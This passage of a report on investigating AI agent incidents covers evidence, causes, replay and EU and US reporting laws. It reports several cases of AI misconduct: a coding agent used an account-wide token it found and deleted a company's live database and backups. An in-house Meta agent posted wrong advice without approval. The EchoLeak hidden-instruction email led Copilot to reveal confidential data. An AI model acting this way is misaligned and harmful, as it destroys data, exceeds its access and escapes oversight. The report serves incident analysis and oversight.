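The wholesaler should also call its bank on the first day. Kim writes in *How AI is changing the fight against invoice fraud* that companies have 48 hours to cancel a transfer through ACH, a US payment network, and five days to start reversing it. Both deadlines would have passed by 28 December. The wholesaler should confirm them with its bank, because Kim is the finance chief of a company that sells invoice software.

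#### The deletion of PocketOS's database

Some agents do damage before anyone can react. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran in Cursor, another company's coding tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so the evidence was split among several companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that a single API call wiped the database and its backups and caused a 30-hour outage.

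Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own description of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. According to Abdelwahab, the agent found a Railway access token on the user's computer. The token gave access to the whole account, and Railway's API accepted the deletion request as it would one from an ordinary deployment script. Railway could therefore see which token the agent had used, but the agent's instructions and the steps that led to the deletion would have been in Cursor's or Anthropic's records.

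Railway recovered the data. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, and it has now added the same delay to its API. The delay protects customers from deletions by agents, thieves and users who make typing mistakes, and Railway doesn't need to know which of them made the API call.

The first reports also overstated the damage. Railway says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a public incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss". Railway says PocketOS got everything back. Investigators can use such entries to find incidents, but should get the facts from the companies involved.

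### Reaching the customer and the cloud partner

If provider A notices the problem first, it may have only a billing address for the wholesaler, and the person who reads that mail may not know the agent exists. Customers should give their providers a security contact that someone checks every day. OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread for almost 36 hours, so in urgent cases the provider should ask the customer to confirm receipt, and phone if no confirmation arrives.

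The wholesaler also has to check that the message is real. A fraudster could pose as provider A and ask for the wholesaler's logs or a new API key. The wholesaler should reply through a phone number or website it already knows. Provider A should include details the wholesaler can check, such as a reply identifier from its log.

If the wholesaler uses provider A's model through Bedrock, AWS may have the requests, but provider A knows more about how its model tends to fail. The wholesaler may have to give AWS permission to share the relevant requests with provider A, or send provider A its own copies.

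### Merging the timelines

The investigators can now combine the records into one timeline. They should match entries by shared identifiers where possible, because clocks can disagree. Suppose the bank's clock runs two minutes behind the wholesaler's. The wholesaler's log shows the clerk's approval at 14:31:40 and the payment at 14:31:42, but the bank's records show the payment at 14:29:42. Someone who sorted the entries by time would conclude that the harness had paid without waiting for the clerk. The payment reference appears in both logs, so matching entries by that reference would reveal the two-minute difference.

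Time zones cause similar mistakes. The usual figure of 84 days for the Medicare incident counts from the US date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. In Australian time, the agent got in early on 19 June, so the gap was 83 days.

The merged timeline should show who recorded each entry, because two entries may come from the same source. Provider A has the words "Payment sent" in request 11, and the wholesaler's log contains the same result. The harness wrote both, so one doesn't corroborate the other. The bank's ledger is independent of the harness, so it can be used to check both entries.

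If each organisation kept its records, it could prove the following:

| Organisation | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | What its model received, and that it asked to pay $7,400 | Whether the payment went out, or what the clerk saw |
| Provider B | Which scanned pages it received and what text its model returned | Whether the wholesaler's tool changed that text afterwards |
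| Wholesaler | Which steps its log contains and which code was in use | That the log is honest, except where other records match |
| Bank | When the money left, which account received it and which login sent the instruction | Why the wholesaler chose that account |

The real supplier can add something that none of them has, a copy of the invoice it actually sent.

### Establishing the cause

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors, such as the model's training, the standing instructions and the harness's code, stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors come from the particular task and include unclear instructions, faulty tools and malicious documents. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent notices, interprets, decides or acts, though the term doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person. These errors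 immediately precede the harm, but system and contextual factors lead to them.

An investigator can use the groups to list possible explanations and then look for the records that would distinguish them. For the false supplier, the main ones are:

| Possible cause | What the records would show | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The invoice and the supplier's file have different bank details, but the sub-agent reports a match | Requests 7–9, at provider A or in the wholesaler's log |
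| Harness fault | The planner's call names the right supplier, but the instruction to the bank contains the wrong account | Provider A's copy of the call and the bank's copy of the instruction |
| Manipulated document | The scan contains the fraudster's bank details, or hidden instructions to the model | The original scan, provider B's copy and the supplier's own invoice |
| Stolen key | The bank made a payment that matches no run in the wholesaler's log | The bank's login records and the wholesaler's log |
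| Careless approval | The clerk's screen showed the mismatch, and she approved the payment anyway | A saved copy of the screen, and the clerk |

The stolen key in this table would have to be for the bank or the payment tool. A thief with only the wholesaler's key to provider A could use the model at the wholesaler's expense, but couldn't reach the payment tool. Provider B's model might also have misread a digit in the account number. That would be a model error too, but the resulting number would be very unlikely to belong to a fraudster.

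Ten minutes passed between the payment call and the clerk's approval. She may have spent them reading the sub-agent's report, or she may have been at lunch and clicked "approve" as soon as she got back, so the delay doesn't show whether she was careless.

#### When several causes combine

A fraudster might forge the invoice, the sub-agent might overlook the new account number, and the clerk might trust the sub-agent's report. If any one of these had not happened, the wholesaler would probably still have its money. Which one someone calls "the cause" therefore depends partly on who they are. Provider A would rather blame the forged invoice or the clerk, and the wholesaler would rather blame the model.

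An incident at Meta shows how this can happen within one company. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that an in-house agent posted technical advice on an internal forum without the approval of the employee who had prompted it. The advice was wrong, and when another employee followed it, engineers gained access for almost two hours to company and user data they weren't allowed to see. Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee who followed the advice could have prevented the incident by checking it. That may be true, but a report that ended there would omit the wrong answer and the missing approval, which Meta could fix for everyone who uses the agent.

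#### Replaying the run

A replay can show whether the agent made a rare mistake or has a lasting weakness. An investigator runs the same supplier check 100 times on the same version of the model, with the real tools disconnected so that no money moves. If the sub-agent accepts the false bank details 90 times, the model or its instructions are unfit for the job. If it accepts them twice, the mistake was rare, and the wholesaler's larger problem is that nothing else caught it.

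This requires the saved inputs and settings, and the model version in use on 4 December. Only provider A can keep an old version of its model available, so the wholesaler may need provider A's help. If provider A has replaced that version, testing the new one can show whether the problem persists, but not how likely it was at the time.

The model's written reasoning could also show whether the sub-agent noticed the mismatch, but it isn't always reliable, and provider A may be the only company that can read it.

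Ezell and colleagues tried their method on EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell's team couldn't determine from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. They would have needed activity logs, the model's reasoning and details of Copilot's defences to find out. They acknowledge that their list of causes is incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a review published a year later, describes incident analysis in AI safety as still "nascent". An investigator should therefore say how confident they are in a cause, and which missing record could change their mind.

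### Notifying those harmed, correcting the fault and closing the case

The wholesaler should warn the people affected before it knows the cause. It can first tell them what happened, what remains unknown and when it will next update them. Some laws also set deadlines for reporting. The wholesaler has to pay the real supplier and explain the delay, while the sending bank can alert the receiving bank.

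Provider A shouldn't contact the supplier without the wholesaler's agreement, because that would reveal a customer's confidential business. But if its terms allow, provider A could search its stored requests for the fraudster's account number and warn other customers whose agents have received the same bank details.

The best correction is probably a new rule in the harness. If the bank details on an invoice differ from those on file, the harness would block the payment until someone had called the supplier on a number the wholesaler already had. ITWeb's *Beyond the red flags*, which relies on a software vendor, also recommends confirming changes through a trusted contact. It warns that a false invoice can pass automated checks when it comes from a supplier's hacked email account. The wholesaler could also improve the sub-agent's instructions but shouldn't rely on them alone, because the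 model might still make mistakes.

Telling the clerk to be more careful would probably achieve less. In PYMNTS's *Accounts Payable Fraud in the Age of AI*, a survey of 150 US finance executives, only 12% strongly agreed that their approval controls keep up with the speed and volume of payments. PYMNTS produced the survey with Bottomline, a payments company that benefits from such concerns, but the result suggests that the wholesaler's clerk may have too much to approve.

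The wholesaler should test the new rule on the saved invoice and then recheck earlier payments. If the agent had used the same weak supplier check on 40 invoices a day for 60 working days, it would have checked about 2,400 invoices. Provider A can help by correcting a weakness in its model, but it can't confirm that the wholesaler fixed its harness unless the wholesaler shares evidence.

The wholesaler can close the case once it has secured its payments, told the people affected and tested the correction. It may never find out whether the clerk read the sub-agent's report. The final record should list unanswered questions like this one, along with the records that would have answered them. The wholesaler should also tell each company when to end its hold. Otherwise, provider A might keep all 360 requests from 4 December indefinitely, although only nine concerned the false supplier.

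## Reporting incidents and disclosing what is known

The wholesaler can probably close its case without telling any AI regulator about the $7,400 payment to a fraudster. The EU and three US states have passed laws that make some AI companies report incidents, but these laws cover severe harms or sensitive uses of AI, and the payment involved neither. An overseer who finds no official report about an agent therefore can't conclude that nothing went wrong.

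### Who has to report what

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does it reach a customer's agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The provider learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, under a code of practice | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Yes, if the harm is serious |
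| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's developer or user becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days at most | The market surveillance authority where it happened | Yes, but the customer usually reports |
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Only in extreme cases |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines that one occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Only in extreme cases |
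| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | Only in extreme cases |

#### The EU's rules for the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" matters for customers' agents because software outside the model carries out actions such as making a payment or opening a valve.

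The deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The provider then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the code, providers should also monitor their models after release and make it easy for customers and users to report problems.

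These duties have applied since August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the 2026 amendments, reports that the AI Office can now demand information, run evaluations and impose fines. These can include daily fines of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover while a breach continues.

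#### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The Act also regulates complete AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Under the Act, the company that develops such a system is its "provider", so this term also covers a customer that builds a recruitment agent on provider A's model. That customer will have to design the agent to log events automatically and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer that uses the agent will have to monitor it, keep its own logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the developer and the authorities. If provider A deletes requests after 30 days, these logs may hold the only copy of those requests for the other five months.

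The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a report as soon as the developer finds that its system probably caused the incident. The report is due at most 15 days after the developer or, where applicable, the user becomes aware of the incident. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) gives two days as the shortest limit. The first report may be incomplete, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), so a company can report before it finishes investigating.

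If the recruitment agent rejected applicants because of their ethnicity, the customer might have to report this to a national authority, and provider A might have to report it to the AI Office. The two reports would be based on different evidence, since provider A might never learn who got the job.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on classification, logging and use to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* describes the delay as covering three sections of one chapter. The incident rule is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. It probably has little effect so far, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. The draft guidance in the European Commission's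 *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* predates the amendments, so it can't settle the question.

#### California, New York and Illinois

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's and Illinois' take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that some Illinois duties start a year later. All three apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and cover only incidents involving those companies' own models. Customers don't have to report incidents, but any member of the public may.

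The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, in which the model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
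- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Customers' agents can fall under these definitions. The law covers the use of a model as well as its development, and it excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model didn't materially contribute to it. But one incident would need more than 135,000 payments of $7,400 to reach the financial threshold, and the 2025 extortion campaign would also have fallen far short.

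The third category could apply more often, because one injury is enough. If a hospital's agent kept running after staff told it to stop, and a patient was hurt, the provider might have to report it. The fourth covers only deception of the provider, so an agent that hides its actions only from the customer doesn't count.

New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions but shorter deadlines. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets the RAISE Act's limit at 72 hours. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* had the same limit when it passed the state senate, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that the final law kept it. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a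 suitable authority, such as the police.

Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face fines for failing to report. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.

### Whether a provider gains by not looking

All these deadlines start when somebody finds something out, which could give a provider an incentive to know less. California's wording is the most exposed to this problem because the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. A provider that never examines its customers' traffic may never discover an incident it has to report.

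A reporting deadline that runs from discovery doesn't count the time an incident goes unnoticed. OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in around 11 August, 54 days after it happened. The incident probably wasn't serious enough for California's law to apply. If it had been, the deadline would have been about 26 August, and there would have been no deadline if OpenAI had never reviewed its old runs. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, so it would have missed the August deadline by about two weeks.

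New York and Illinois partly close this gap, because a developer there can't delay its report by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion from facts it already has. But this applies only once the developer has learned those facts. In the earlier example of 10 million runs, a provider that stopped after the first check would have about 10,000 flags, nearly all of them false, and probably no reasonable belief about any of them. It is also unclear whether a company has "learned" something when its software raises an alert that nobody reads.

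Sometimes the company required to report an incident can't see the evidence. If a customer runs Claude on Amazon Bedrock, the state laws would require Anthropic to report an incident it may know nothing about. They wouldn't require a report from AWS, even though AWS may have the text.

Monitoring duties are meant to prevent this, and the EU's are the strongest. A provider that must "keep track of" serious incidents can't defend itself by saying it never looked. But Article 55 doesn't specify how much traffic a provider must keep or check, so a company could do fairly little and claim to comply.

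The state laws work more indirectly. Large developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for breaking it. But the developers decide what to promise, so one that promised only to read complaints from customers might comply while never checking an agent's requests. From 2028, large developers in Illinois will also need an annual independent audit. In the version that the state senate passed, the auditor checks compliance with the framework and assesses the company's internal controls. It could therefore find that a company wasn't running the monitoring system it had described, but it couldn't fail a company for promising too little.

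On the wording alone, a provider can still reduce its reporting duties by monitoring less, more easily in the US than in the EU. Providers have other reasons to monitor, such as catching stolen keys and attempts to copy their models. The states also keep incident reports out of public records, which makes reporting less embarrassing. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive further by starting the reporting period when a provider would have learned the facts through reasonable monitoring. They would then have to define "reasonable", perhaps with minimum standards for retention and review.

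Kolt treats this kind of problem as information asymmetry, in which the party doing the work knows more than the party responsible for checking it. With customers' agents, the asymmetry occurs twice, because the regulator depends on the provider for information and the provider depends on the customer.

An incident report should state what the provider couldn't see. When New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act, her statement allowed for this if another company had modified the model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amending bill has no such clause, but under it developers can still describe the limits of their knowledge, and large developers can argue that someone else caused the harm. Provider A could blame the wholesaler's harness, for example, but it would still have to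 report a critical safety incident on time.

### What privacy law lets a provider inspect

Data protection law limits how far a provider can answer criticism of its monitoring by reading more of its customers' text. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the wholesaler would normally be the controller of any personal data in its invoices, because it decides why and how to use the data. Provider A would be the processor and could generally handle the data only on the wholesaler's instructions.

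If provider A searches the invoices for its own purposes, such as finding criminals among its customers, it probably becomes a controller for that search. It then needs its own legal basis, has to inform the people concerned, and may use only the data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. Preventing serious misuse is a good reason to process some data, but a much weaker reason to let staff browse ordinary invoices or to keep them for years in case they prove useful.

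The AI Act doesn't override these limits. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes made in July, shows that EU law on personal data and confidential communications applies alongside the Act. A provider could cite its duty to track serious incidents as a reason for some monitoring, but would still have to choose methods that fit the purpose. Automated checks, short retention and a small group of approved reviewers are easier to justify than unrestricted access.

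An overseer should be sceptical if a provider says privacy prevents it from disclosing how many requests it checked or how many flags it reviewed, because these totals needn't reveal anything about a person.

Data protection law can also require reports of incidents far too small for the AI laws to cover. Suppose the wholesaler's agent emailed a file of employees' salaries to a supplier. If the GDPR applied, the wholesaler would normally have 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to tell the data protection authority. If provider A noticed first, it would have to tell the wholesaler without undue delay. For most business agents, these duties will probably matter sooner than the laws on catastrophic risk.

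### What companies publish beyond incident reports

No law described here requires companies to publish threat reports like Anthropic's, and companies that do publish them rarely say how much traffic they searched. Ten cases found in 5% of the traffic would suggest a much bigger problem than ten found in all of it.

California's law requires a developer to publish a transparency report with a new model. A system card, the document in which a provider describes a new model's abilities and risks, can serve as that report. The report covers the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and a large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require figures on how well the developer can monitor the model once customers have built agents with it.

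Providers could get some of the missing information if their usage policies required customers to report incidents. A provider could set a far lower threshold than any state has, such as requiring a report whenever an agent pays the wrong account. The wholesaler would then have to tell provider A about the $7,400, and provider A could look for the same weakness elsewhere. Customers might not report incidents if they feared losing access, so the provider should promise not to suspend anyone merely for an honest report.

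Outsiders have also surveyed agents directly. The first edition of the *AI Agent Index*, a public database, documented 67 agents (Casper et al., 2025). Only 19.4% had a published safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported an external safety evaluation. A later edition examined 30 prominent agents and again found that most developers shared little about safety.

These surveys make it easy to compare products and see which developers disclose nothing. But they rely largely on public documents and developers' own answers, so when a survey finds no policy, the company may not have one or may keep it private. The surveys also can't cover the many agents that companies build for internal use. The wholesaler's invoice agent, for example, has no product page, and nobody outside the company would know to include it.

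### A proposal for a statement of visibility

Overseers would learn more if each provider regularly published how much of its customers' activity it can examine. None of the laws described here requires this, and the contents proposed below don't come from an existing standard.

| Subject | What the provider would publish |
|---|---|
| Access | The share of requests whose text it receives, and who holds the rest |
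| Retention | The share it keeps, and for how long |
| Linking | The share it can link into runs, by which method, and how often the links are wrong |
| Automated checks | The share it checks one request at a time, and the share it checks across several requests |
| Human review | How many flags it raised, how many a person reviewed, and the typical delay |
| Accuracy | How many reviewed flags were correct, and an estimate of the cases it missed |
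| Customer alerts | How many alerts it sent, and how many customers replied |

A provider could truthfully advertise that it "checks every request it receives" even if it could examine only 40 of every 100 requests to its models as part of a longer task. Suppose a cloud company handles 25 of the 100 and doesn't share the text. Another 15 arrive under zero data retention. The provider keeps the other 60 for 30 days but can link only 40 of them into runs.

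The statement should give separate figures for each route, since a single average could hide a route that nobody monitors across requests. It should also include what the provider counted, such as tokens or requests, because agents can account for most of the tokens but a much smaller share of the requests, as the OpenRouter data showed.

An attacker could use the published figures to choose the route with the weakest monitoring, so a provider could publish rounded figures and give the exact ones to regulators and auditors. A provider would also be tempted to make its figures look better without improving its monitoring, for instance by linking requests so loosely that unrelated runs merge. It should therefore publish the error rate alongside the share of requests it links.

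A provider that didn't look for incidents would at least have to disclose that in such a statement. New York could require one without passing another law, because the office that will run the RAISE Act may consider further reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. In Illinois, a large developer could include the statement in its framework, and the auditor could then check the figures against the company's systems.
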